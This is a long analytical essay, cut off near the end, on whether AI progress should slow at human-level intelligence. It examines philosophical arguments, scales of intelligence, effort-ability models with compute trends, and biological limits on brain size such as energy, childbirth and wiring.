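# Whether human-level intelligence is harder to exceed than to reach

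## What it would mean for human level to be a plateau

Researchers have long measured progress in artificial intelligence (AI) against human ability. Some people expect that progress to slow near human level, because they think going from human to twice-human ability is much harder than going from half-human to human. Others regard human level as an arbitrary point, a product of biology and history, and see no reason why machines should slow down there. The disagreement affects predictions of when, if ever, anyone will build a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A forecaster who simply extends past trends assumes that AI will move beyond human level at about the pace at which it got there, an assumption that would be false if human level were a plateau.

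Human level means the ability of a typical adult on a task, which is often well below that of an expert. A plateau at human level means that the effort needed for each further gain in ability rises sharply at that point. Under ordinary diminishing returns, each gain also takes more effort than the last, but the pattern is the same below and above human level. Someone can therefore expect diminishing returns everywhere without expecting a plateau at human level.

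### Four versions of the claim

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) worked through most of the ways progress could stall at human level. He was examining a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It would design a better machine, which would design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion." Chalmers asked what someone must deny to reject this conclusion, and his answers contain four different claims that people could mean when they call human level a plateau.

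The boldest version of the claim is that people are near the upper limit of intelligence. Chalmers grants that physics and the principles of computation may set a limit somewhere, but he sees little reason to put it near human cognition and thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached it. In his blog essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that every physical quantity is finite, as far as science knows, so reason is presumably finite too. He asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the limit. But a finite limit can still be very far above human intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh finds no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or close to a limit, and equally little reason to suppose that any limit must lie far beyond it.

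A weaker claim is that human intelligence is a local maximum, meaning that more intelligent minds are possible but cannot be reached by small steps, because every small change to a human-like mind makes it worse. Chalmers doubts this because minds can vary in so many ways that some series of small improvements probably exists. He adds that designers do not have to work in small steps. They can identify a promising design quite different from existing ones and move to it directly, though he allows that some designs might stay out of reach. Whether a mind is at a local maximum also depends on which changes are available. An engineer who can rewrite a design may easily improve it even if small genetic changes cannot.

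Higher levels might also be reachable, but with each step taking far more work than the one before. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a 10 per cent gain in intelligence that leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation of machines, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if that series continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21 per cent. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of these obstacles, but he still leans towards what he calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He considers the difference in their design ability fairly small, yet it led to a computer in Turing's case and nothing of importance in the other. This is one anecdote, and Turing had a great deal of other people's mathematics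 to work with.

Finally, people might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, even if greater intelligence is possible. This has to be a claim about general ability, since people have already built chess programs that beat every human player. Chalmers finds it implausible too, but he describes how a method could reach human level and then stop. He calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain on a computer, may not be either, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible to him, because researchers can keep improving the algorithm and running it for longer.

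All four claims fit the definition of a plateau as a sharp rise in effort. The upper limit is the extreme case, where no amount of effort produces a further gain. Different evidence counts against the claims, though. A single machine with much greater general ability than any person would refute both the upper limit and the builders' limit, but not the claim about rising costs, which is compatible with slow and expensive progress past human level. Writers also differ in what they count as exceeding human level. Chalmers requires a machine to be more intelligent than the most intelligent person, so a system that overtook the typical adult but stalled within the range of experts would not count.

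### What "twice as intelligent" could mean

A ranking of minds is enough to state the claim that people are near an upper limit. But the claim that the next step takes far more effort than the last requires amounts of intelligence, because it compares going from half of human level to human level with going from human level to twice that. No agreed scale of intelligence provides these amounts.

The best-known scale, the intelligence quotient (IQ), ranks people. Testers put the raw scores of a sample of the population in order and fit them to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points. A person with an IQ of 100 therefore does not have twice the ability of a person with an IQ of 50. On the same curve, about one person in 76 billion would score 200, and only some eight billion people are alive. "Twice the average IQ" is thus a rank that probably nobody holds, not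 a measure of how much more such a person could do. The problem is worse for machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), points out that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and that nobody should conclude from this that they have human-level general intelligence. A machine can be good at such puzzles without having the other abilities that may accompany that skill in people.

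Whether progress appears to level off can also depend on how it is measured. In some tasks, a single mistake in a long chain of steps ruins the result. A system that gets 99 per cent of steps right has a 90 per cent chance of completing about 10 in a row without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of completing about 105. This improvement is less than one percentage point when measured by accuracy, but roughly tenfold when measured by the length of chain the system can complete.

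Chalmers points out that if Good's argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. Walsh makes a similar point about growth, noting that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers responds by admitting only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive judgements of intelligence. That may be good enough for superintelligence, where the gap would be large on any sensible measure. It helps little with a plateau, because intuition is too imprecise to distinguish a step that takes four times the resources of the last one from a step that takes forty times.

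Some scales do allow "twice". Speed is the obvious one, but it is not quite what people mean by intelligence. Chalmers distinguishes the two and does not count a machine as more intelligent merely because it runs faster. Walsh borrows an example from the novelist Vernor Vinge, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. A better candidate is the length of task a system can complete at a fixed success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Eight hours is twice four hours, and this scale does not depend on a bell curve. It remains open whether an eight-hour task takes twice the ability of a four-hour task, or the same ability and more persistence.

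*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the most ambitious attempt at a scale of intelligence that makes no reference to people. It starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. Seemingly any game, puzzle or test fits this form. The rewards from any one environment can add up to at most 1. The agent's score is a weighted sum of the total reward it can expect in each environment that a computer program could describe. Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves its weight, so simpler environments count for more.

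Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would get a very low score, since it earns its reward in one fairly complicated environment and next to nothing anywhere else. A crude program that just keeps a table of which actions brought rewards after which observations would score higher. The weights given to the environments come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, the score would need another weighting, which might rank agents differently.

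Even if one accepts the weights, the Legg-Hutter measure gives no usable definition of "twice as intelligent as a human". No program can compute the length of the shortest description in general, so nobody can work out a typical adult's exact score. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. The scale also has a maximum, because rewards are capped, and a theoretical agent called AIXI reaches it. An agent that scored more than half the maximum could therefore never double its score.

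The measure does offer a picture of intelligence as a continuum. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it in this loose way in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter. They describe the score as rising smoothly with computing power, given ideal algorithms, while the abilities of actual systems may be very uneven from task to task. The proviso about ideal algorithms matters a lot because a plateau would be a limit of the algorithms people actually have.

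Kelly thinks the search for a scale is a mistake. He argues that there is no ladder of intelligence, just as there is no ladder of evolution. If there were, zoologists should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, but they have no such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but its other abilities are weak by comparison. Calculators and search engines likewise exceed people on some dimensions but not others. Kelly also expects trade-offs, on the engineering principle that nobody can optimise every dimension at once. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

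Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the objection more carefully. They accept that general intelligence is a matter of degree, but it varies along a huge number of dimensions, and they see no non-arbitrary way to combine these into one number. If one person lists every type of task, weights them, and finds that a system has intelligence 3.56, someone else with different but equally plausible weights will get a very different figure. They regard "human level" as a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard, because it favours whatever our species happens to be good at. They also note that talk of exponentially growing intelligence presupposes a linear order. Talk of intelligence levelling off requires the same assumption.

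This objection is a serious problem for the phrase "twice as intelligent as a person", but less of one for the underlying question, which can be asked about one ability at a time. Chalmers himself shows how to drop the word "intelligence" and argue about specific capacities, such as programming ability, that can be compared between systems. A plateau then means that, on a given task, gains become sharply harder to make around the point where machines match a typical adult. If abilities are as separate as Kelly thinks, it would be an odd coincidence for this to happen on many tasks at once, unless the slowdowns had a common cause.

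### The cost ratio

For a given task and a scale on which "twice" makes sense, the dispute is about the effort ratio: the effort needed to go from human to twice-human ability, divided by the effort needed to go from half-human to human. To see what different ratios would and would not mean, let ability equal cumulative effort raised to a power *a*, and set both to 1 at human level, so that one unit of effort is the total needed to reach that level. A smaller *a* means more steeply diminishing returns.

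Reaching twice-human ability takes a total effort of 2^(1/*a*), so the step up from human level takes 2^(1/*a*) − 1. Reaching half-human ability takes (1/2)^(1/*a*), so the step from there to human level takes 1 − (1/2)^(1/*a*). The step up from human level therefore takes exactly 2^(1/*a*) times as much effort as the step before it.

| Returns to effort | Effort, half-human to human | Effort, human to twice-human | Cost ratio | Time for the two steps if effort grows tenfold a year |
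|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 years, then 0.3 |
| *a* = 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 years, then 0.6 |
| *a* = 0.1 | 0.999 | 1,023 | 1,024 | 3 years, then 3 |
| *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 at human level | 0.75 | 1,023 | 1,364 | 0.6 years, then 3 |

In every row, the step beyond human level takes more effort than the step up to it, even with *a* = 1, where ability rises in direct proportion to effort. But human level has no special place in the first three rows, because within each of them every doubling of ability takes more effort than the one before by the same factor, including doublings far below human level. Reaching twice-human ability could therefore take a thousand times more effort than the previous step did without human level being a plateau.

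The time column looks different because effort has been growing. A common measure of effort in AI is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues combine three trends from roughly the last decade. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on it grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms improve about threefold, meaning they need a third of the computing for the same result. Multiplying these gives yearly growth of 11.25 times, which they round down to ten. They warn that the true figure could be significantly larger or smaller, and they cite an estimate of sixfold a year for the algorithmic gains alone.

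When cumulative effort grows tenfold a year, every doubling of ability takes the same time, about 0.3 years divided by *a*. Each doubling requires more effort than the last, but the growth in effort offsets this. Progress therefore slows at human level only in the last row of the table, where *a* drops from 0.5 to 0.1 just as machines draw level with people, and the doubling time rises from about seven months to three years. Had *a* stayed at 0.5, ability would have grown about 32-fold in those three years.

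Progress can also slow near human level because effort is growing more slowly. If effort grew only fourfold a year, each step would take one year with *a* = 0.5 and five years with *a* = 0.1. If developers spent the same amount every year, the time for each step would be proportional to its cost, and with *a* = 0.5 the step beyond human level would take four times as long as the one before it. A funding squeeze that began as AI reached human level could easily be mistaken for a plateau.

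The inventor Ray Kurzweil told Kelly that each further level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithmic complexity, so levels arrive one at a time at a steady rate. If ability is the number of levels, going from human to twice-human takes twice as long as going from half-human to human, because it adds twice as many levels. Again, nothing in particular changes at human level. Genewein and colleagues treat this slow case and the proportional case (*a* = 1) as the two ends of a range, and think the truth could lie anywhere in that range, including either end.

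A plateau would show up as a break in the relation between effort and ability, and a slowdown in calendar time is poor evidence for it. Ability also has to be measured on a scale that wasn't designed around people, or the scale itself may cause the break. If the hardest questions on a test are ones that good human candidates can just about answer, every system will level off near the top of the human range, even if it could have answered harder ones.

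### The opposite claim, that human level is a tipping point

Many writers have instead expected progress to speed up once AI reaches human level. Walsh quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that human-level AI leads quickly to greater-than-human-level AI, and that the period when people and machines are roughly matched will likely be brief. The usual reason, which comes from Good, is that once machines can do AI research, they add to the effort that produces the next machines.

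In the formula, this is mostly a claim about how fast effort grows, whereas a plateau is a claim about *a*. Both could be true. If *a* fell from 0.5 to 0.1 at human level as machines started to contribute to research, effort would have to grow 100,000-fold a year instead of tenfold to keep the next step down to 0.6 years. A smaller speed-up would make the plateau less pronounced, but it would still be noticeable.

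Walsh thinks human level is special in neither way. Human intelligence covers a range on a spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human, since people differ. Those who expect a tipping point seldom make clear whether machines have to pass the average person or the cleverest person who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin both showed that we are less special than we supposed, and Walsh expects AI to show this again. He finds it circular to reply that people are unique in being able to design new intelligence, because this assumes that people are clever enough to design a machine that can start a runaway process, which is the point in dispute. He still predicted in 2016 that machines would reach superhuman intelligence in 30 or 40 years, and denied only that exponential runaway growth would follow.

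Walsh's appeal to Copernicus is a sensible starting presumption but little more. He concedes that some level of intelligence may be a tipping point but sees no reason for it to be ours, and the same concession applies to a plateau. Human level could also matter for machines even if people are not special in nature, because people build the machines and wrote most of what the machines learn from. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least where many AI systems work together, and they expect the stopping point to depend on diminishing returns or on hard limits to effective compute. Anyone who expects AI to stop at human level has to name something that makes further gains harder there and show that it applies to machines as well as to brains.

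## What a larger or faster brain would cost the body

The most familiar reasons to expect difficulty just above human level are biological. A brain uses a great deal of food, has to pass through a birth canal before it is fully grown, and depends on nerve fibres that take up space and carry signals slowly. If these problems grew steeply worse just beyond the present size of the human brain, they could explain why people are no cleverer than they are. But they are problems with having a larger brain, and among people, brain size is only weakly correlated with test scores.

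### Energy

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the brain's share of the energy a body uses at rest at 3 to 4 per cent in most mammals, about 8 per cent in monkeys and apes, and 20 to 25 per cent in human adults. In humans, the share is highest early in life, at roughly 87 per cent in newborns and 44 per cent in five-year-olds.

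*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) estimated how much energy a neuron uses in mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and people. It combined other researchers' measurements of brain glucose use in awake animals with neuron counts from Herculano-Houzel's own group, which had dissolved brain tissue and counted the neurons' nuclei in a sample. The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse brain, yet glucose use per neuron varies only 1.4-fold across the six species, with no trend by brain size. The average is about 6 kilocalories (kcal) a day per billion neurons. For 86 billion neurons, the usual human figure, that is 516 kcal a day, or about 25 watts.

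Doubling the number of neurons would therefore require another 516 kcal a day. If the brain now uses a fifth of the body's energy, a person's total needs would rise by a fifth and the brain's share would go from 20 to 33 per cent. Going from 43 to 86 billion neurons adds 258 kcal, half as much, so the cost ratio, measured in neurons, is 2. That is the ratio for ability that rises in direct proportion to effort, and it doesn't change at 86 billion. Children would have more trouble than adults. If the rest of the body needed as much energy as before, doubling the brain's energy use would raise a newborn's resting energy needs by 87 per cent and a five-year-old's by 44 per cent.

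The figure of 6 kcal is an average over neurons that use very different amounts of energy. About 80 per cent of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps to coordinate movement. A neuron in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer responsible for most reasoning, uses nearly 20 times as much energy as one in the cerebellum. Herculano-Houzel estimates that the 16 billion human cortical neurons use about 249 kcal a day, so doubling only those would take less extra energy than doubling every neuron in the brain. Her average also applies only to brains with the usual mix of neurons. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, which is about three times the size of ours, but 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum and only about 6 billion were elsewhere.

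Estimating energy use from brain volume gives a slightly lower figure. Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that the brain's energy use rises as its volume to the power 0.86. On that rule, a brain of twice the volume needs about 82 per cent more energy, which for a person is some 420 kcal more a day. Energy use still rises faster with volume in the brain than in the body. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, a hundredfold increase in volume multiplies a brain's energy use by about 50 and a body's by about 31. Karbowski inferred that each neuron uses more energy in a larger brain, assuming that neuron density falls with brain size in the same way in all mammals. Herculano-Houzel rejects the inference because rodents and primates differ in this respect. The disagreement makes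 little difference to the estimated energy needed to double a human brain.

The figure of 86 billion neurons is also disputed. It comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, pointed out that such a small sample places the male average only between 73 and 99 billion, with 95 per cent confidence. The one other study he could find used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion, with a confidence interval of 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, but adjusting for weight raises their average only to about 79 billion, and within the group the heavier brains did not have more neurons. Lent, whose laboratory produced the women's counts, defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025) and answered the criticism of small samples by stressing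 the difficulty of studying human brains after death.

Goriely seems right that the data do not support a precise neuron count. But whatever the exact count, doubling it would take about twice the energy the brain uses now. Researchers measure the brain's glucose use directly, so if there are fewer neurons, each one must use more. With 67 billion neurons, each would use about 28 per cent more energy than Herculano-Houzel calculated, which is just below the figure for the squirrel, the highest of her six species.

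It is less certain that food limited brain size in the past. Herculano-Houzel estimates that an orangutan's brain has 30 billion neurons and uses 180 kcal a day. In months when fruit is scarce, a female finds at most about 1,800 kcal a day and loses weight. An ancestor with a brain of that size would have needed another 180 kcal a day to double its neurons, and Herculano-Houzel suggests that cooking made this possible, since it gets more energy out of food and shortens the time spent eating. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* disputes the model behind this idea. The earlier model estimated the energy gained per hour of foraging from ten non-human primates that live mainly on plants, so it didn't allow for a diet with more meat and fat. Both sides are reconstructing the diets of extinct species and can't test their assumptions directly. Today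 the extra 516 kcal, the energy in about 130 grams of glucose, would be easy to find in any rich country.

Running the same neurons faster would also take more energy. In the cortex, signalling between neurons accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of glucose use, and the energy a neuron needs changes in proportion to how often it fires. A brain whose neurons fired twice as often would thus need almost twice the energy. Herculano-Houzel suspects that neurons already work close to the limit of their energy supply. A visual stimulus raises energy production in the visual cortex of an awake person by only 8 to 12 per cent, whereas anaesthesia that removes consciousness cuts the brain's consumption by about 45 per cent. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the small rise could also mean that looking at something takes little extra activity.

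### Birth and growth

Anthropologists have traditionally explained the size of the newborn's brain by the shape of the pelvis. Upright walking favoured a compact pelvis while brains were evolving to be larger and needed a wider birth canal, a conflict that Sherwood Washburn named the "obstetrical dilemma". On this account, humans came to be born early as a compromise. A human newborn's brain is less than 30 per cent of its adult size, compared with about 40 per cent for a chimpanzee's, and the human newborn is far more helpless.

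Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012) challenged this in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (altriciality is helplessness at birth). They found that human pregnancy lasts 37 days longer than expected for a primate of our body mass, and produces a brain 47 per cent larger than a newborn gorilla's. They calculated that a human baby born at a newborn chimpanzee's stage of brain development would have a brain of 640 cubic centimetres instead of 350 to 400. If the head is roughly a sphere, the entrance to the birth canal would have to be about 3 centimetres wider. Some women already have a pelvis that wide. A wider pelvis also did not seem to make walking harder. In measurements of 15 men and women, the distance between the hip joints did not predict the leverage against which the hip muscles had to work.

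Dunsworth and colleagues proposed that the mother's metabolism sets the limit instead. A fetus needs more energy as it grows, but a pregnant woman can sustain only about 2.1 times her pre-pregnancy basal metabolic rate, the rate at which her body used energy at complete rest. Labour begins when the fetus needs more than she can supply.

That ceiling, which came from measurements of 12 British women, has not held up well. In *Take it to the limit*, Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023) pooled 12 studies of 303 women in eight countries and found that average energy use kept rising towards birth, with no sign of levelling off. In four of the studies, it exceeded the supposed maximum by the 36th week. Differences in energy use between the groups were not associated with differences in the timing of birth. Cordey and colleagues calculated that a fetus would have to weigh 4.9 kilograms at 40 weeks for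 its needs to reach the ceiling, and few babies are that heavy. Some of the pooled studies were very small, one with only six women, and their methods varied. Even so, a hard limit on the mother's metabolism should have been visible in more of them.

The pelvic explanation has returned in a broader form. *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, by Grunstra, Betti, Webb, Haeusler and colleagues (2023), reanalysed the walking data and found that energy use does rise with hip width, though weakly. It also points to the pelvic floor, the sheet of muscle that holds up the abdominal organs. A wider birth canal leaves this muscle a larger gap to span, which raises the risk of prolapse and incontinence. Fossil evidence is consistent with this. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* reports that Neanderthal and modern women have very similar pelves in the regions that matter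 for childbirth but differ in those that matter for walking, so the main conflict may have been between childbirth and the pelvic floor. The tight fit may also be much older than large brains. In the simulations in *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern*, even australopithecines, our small-brained upright relatives, could not on average have delivered infants whose brains were as large a share of adult size as a newborn ape's.

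Grunstra and colleagues argue that obstructed labour persists because larger newborns survive better, up to the point where the head no longer fits through the birth canal and the danger rises abruptly. Since babies and mothers vary, even a population with the best average size will always include some pairs beyond that point. The argument comes from a mathematical model, and they acknowledge that nobody has observed the process directly.

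Humans are not at the limit of how tightly a primate newborn's head can fit the birth canal, whatever keeps the human canal narrow. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, fitted three-dimensional models of newborn heads into mothers' pelves. Humans have the tightest fit of any living ape, but galagos, squirrel monkeys and patas monkeys have tighter ones. A newborn squirrel monkey's head is larger than the canal and gets through partly because the face comes first. This tight fit makes birth dangerous, and in one captive colony of squirrel monkeys 16 per cent of infants were stillborn.

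These constraints apply to the newborn's brain, but most human brain growth happens after birth. If the adult brain doubled in size and the newborn's grew in proportion, the newborn's would measure 700 to 800 cubic centimetres, more than in the calculation by Dunsworth and colleagues. If the newborn's brain stayed its current size, the child would need either faster growth at an age when the brain already takes most of the body's energy, or a longer childhood. The mother would also have to supply some of the extra energy, since, according to *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, women reach their highest sustained energy use while breastfeeding, not while pregnant. The difficulty of birth therefore makes a larger adult brain harder to grow but does not set a maximum size for it, and a caesarean section avoids the pelvis.

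### Wiring and delay

The brain's grey matter contains the cell bodies of neurons and their short connections. Its white matter consists of long fibres, most with a fatty insulating sheath, that link distant regions. As brains get larger, white matter grows faster than grey matter, mostly because of geometry. Suppose a brain doubles in volume and in number of neurons, and each neuron keeps the same number of long fibres. The brain now has twice as many fibres, and each must be about 26 per cent longer, because distances grow with the cube root of volume. White matter therefore grows about 2.5-fold while grey matter doubles.

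Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared 59 species of mammal in 2000 and found that white matter grows as grey matter to the power 1.23, so each doubling of grey matter comes with about 2.3 times as much white matter. White matter would grow much faster if every neuron had to stay connected to the same fraction of all the others. Doubling the neurons would then take four times as many fibres and about five times as much white matter.

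Longer fibres also mean longer delays. A signal that travels at 5 metres a second takes 20 milliseconds to cover 10 centimetres. In a brain of twice the volume, the same journey is 12.6 centimetres and takes about 25 milliseconds. Thicker fibres would help, since speed in an insulated fibre rises roughly in proportion to its diameter. To restore the old delay, every fibre would have to be 26 per cent thicker, which increases its cross-section by 59 per cent. White matter would then reach four times its original volume instead of 2.5 times. The extra bulk would push regions of the brain further apart, so the fibres would have to be longer still, and therefore thicker still.

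Thinner nerve fibres take up less space but carry signals more slowly. Halving a fibre's diameter cuts its volume by three-quarters but doubles the delay. Fibres also have a minimum thickness, because in a very thin fibre the random opening of a few channels in the membrane can set off a false signal.

The remaining way to avoid the wiring problem is to change the brain's layout. A larger brain can do more of its processing locally and give each neuron fewer long fibres, but its regions would then exchange less information. The severity of the wiring problem depends on how much ability this would lose, which nobody knows.

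Differences between existing mammals suggest that the physical demands of a larger brain are less fixed than they look. In rodents, neurons become larger and sparser as brains grow. Herculano-Houzel's figures imply that a brain of twice the mass has only about 1.55 times as many neurons in rodents, but about 1.84 times as many in primates. The human brain has about ten times the number expected in a rodent brain of its size. Primates avoided much of the extra demand by packing their neurons differently, but someone who had studied only rodents could easily have concluded that the demands rise steeply far below human level.

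In a 2014 review, the neuroscientist Michel Hofman estimated that the brain's processing capacity would peak at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present human size, and argued that further growth would make the brain less efficient. The estimate extends trends from existing mammals far past any living primate and assumes that the larger brain would keep the same general design, with the same kinds of neurons and fibres. No real brain provides a good test, since the elephant's is about the right size but has nearly all its neurons in the cerebellum. The figure is a rough guess, and it offers little support for a plateau at human level. If Hofman is right, wiring would allow a brain more than twice as large as ours before further growth made it worse.

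### Trade-offs between abilities

Improving one mental ability might also worsen another. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig made this argument in 2011, in a paper that the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren’t We Smarter Already* summarises. They note that small molecular changes can improve memory, as in mice with extra receptors of a certain type in the hippocampus, a region that matters for memory. They argue that if better memory were always an advantage, natural selection should already have made such changes common.

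Hills and Hertwig argue, in part, that more of a good trait can make a person worse at the same task. Their main example is attention. Suppose that staying with one activity for *t* seconds brings a total return *F*(*t*), that each further second adds less, and that switching to something else takes *T* seconds. The average return is *F*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*), which is highest when the return from one more second equals that average. In their illustration, *F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) and switching takes 5 seconds, so the best time to stay is about 2.9 seconds. Leaving after one second lowers the average return by 28 per cent, and staying for ten lowers it by 36 per cent. A drug that prolongs attention would therefore help someone who gives up too soon but harm someone who already stays long enough.

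Experiments with stimulants show roughly this pattern. Randall, Shneerson and File found in 2005 that modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, improved performance only in participants with lower IQs. In a 2009 experiment by Farah and colleagues, amphetamine helped weak performers on a word-association test of creativity and made strong performers worse. These trials are Hills and Hertwig's firmest evidence, but they tested only a few drugs that act on alertness and attention. They do not rule out that something else could help able people.

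The evidence for trade-offs between different abilities is more mixed. Some experimental support comes from work on savants, people with one spectacular skill and severe difficulties elsewhere. Researchers have reported savant-like skills in healthy volunteers after briefly suppressing part of the brain with magnetic pulses. Other laboratory findings only compare people. Those with a large working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind, more often miss their own name in a conversation they are not following. Hills and Hertwig count this as a cost, but it could equally be a sign of good concentration. Their best-known example is one man, Solomon Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to the psychologist Alexander Luria to have no clear limits. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at remembering faces because they kept changing, but the idea that his memory caused this difficulty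 is an interpretation.

Hills and Hertwig's claim about inherited disease is conjecture and does not strengthen the case for trade-offs. They cite a 2006 proposal by Cochran, Hardy and Harpending that natural selection raised the average IQ of Ashkenazi Jews and, as a side effect, made Tay-Sachs and related diseases of the nervous system more common. The proposal isn't based on any experiment showing that carrying one copy of such a gene variant makes people more intelligent. Chance alone could explain why the diseases became more common. When a population descends from a small number of people, a harmful variant that one of them carried can become common among their descendants. Average test scores can also differ between groups because of schooling and other circumstances.

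Hills thinks that drugs may improve particular abilities but that a "supermind", better at everything, is very unlikely. Scientific American asked him about the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over recent decades, which looks like a general improvement with no obvious drawback. He replied that the gains are mostly in the lower half of the distribution and that the smartest people do not seem to be getting smarter. This could be because able people are near a limit, or because schooling and health improved most for those who used to have least. Also, a trade-off that was best for our ancestors' survival need not be best for solving problems now. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg have proposed a way to judge when people could improve on the results of evolution.

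### Which limits apply to machines

*Human Brain/Cloud Interface* puts the power use of a human brain at 15 to 25 watts. The research organisation Epoch AI put the largest operational AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, enough for some 47 million brains at 20 watts each. A data centre can serve many users at once or train several models, so the figure does not compare one mind with another, but it does show how much more power is available to machines. An ancestor who needed a few hundred more kilocalories a day might have starved in a bad season, whereas a company that needs twice the power has to pay for it and find a supplier. Electricity can limit AI, but its price does not jump when a machine reaches human ability.

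Machines do share the problem of distance. Larger systems need more and longer connections, which take money and power. But a signal in an optical fibre covers a kilometre in about 5 microseconds, thousands of times less than the 20 milliseconds a nerve signal took to travel 10 centimetres in the example above. Machines also share the attention problem, since any system with limited time has to decide when to give up on one approach and try another. But a developer can run several copies that persist for different lengths of time, which a single person cannot do.

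| Limit | How it acts on a brain | How firm the evidence is | Does a machine share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Twice the neurons need about 516 kcal more a day | Good for the cost; disputed as a limit on human evolution | Partly: machines need power, but on a budget millions of times larger |
| Width of the pelvis | The newborn's head has to fit through the birth canal | Good for the tight fit; disputed as to its cause | No |
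| Mother's metabolism | The fetus may outgrow the mother's energy supply | Weak: pooled studies show no common ceiling | No |
| Growth in childhood | The brain takes most of a newborn's resting energy | Good for the present cost; the effect of a larger brain is an extrapolation | No, though training takes time and power |
| Wiring and delay | White matter and signal times grow with size | Good for the trend; speculative for a best size of 3,500 cubic centimetres | Partly: connections cost money and power, but signals are far faster |
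| Persistence against switching | Too much focus lowers performance | Experiments with a few stimulants | Yes, though copies can use different settings |
| Trade-offs between abilities | A gain in one ability may weaken another | Mixed: some experiments, comparisons between people and single cases | Possibly within one system; developers can combine specialised ones |
| Inherited disease | Variants that aid intelligence might cause illness | Conjecture | No |

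## Whether natural selection had reached a limit

Our ancestors' brains tripled in size over millions of years despite the disadvantages of a larger brain, and then stopped growing. Those disadvantages alone therefore do not settle why people are not cleverer. Perhaps a brain of this general kind could not be much cleverer. Perhaps it could, but cleverer people would not have had more surviving children. Or intelligence may still have been rising when people began to farm and build cities, which is very recent in evolutionary terms. The first explanation might also apply to machines, depending on what causes the limit. The other two concern how our ancestors lived and how much time they had.

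### From apes to people

The human and chimpanzee lines split about six million years ago, or some 240,000 generations at 25 years each. Brains in the human line have since grown from roughly 400 cubic centimetres, about the size of a chimpanzee's today, to about 1,350. The number of neurons rose by a similar factor. Herculano-Houzel estimates that orangutans have 30 billion neurons, and the usual figure for humans is nearly three times that.

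In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) argues that these increases are small relative to the gains in ability they brought. If every modest gain in ability needed ten times more brain than the one before, the human brain would have to be hundreds of times larger than an ape's. He also sees no sign that progress slowed. He puts 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus*, an upright ancestor with an ape-sized brain, and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. Their typical brain volumes are about 450, 850 and 1,350 cubic centimetres, so the brain grew by about 125 cubic centimetres per million years in the earlier period and about 280 in the later one. Growth also sped up slightly when measured in doublings, from 0.29 to 0.37 per million years.

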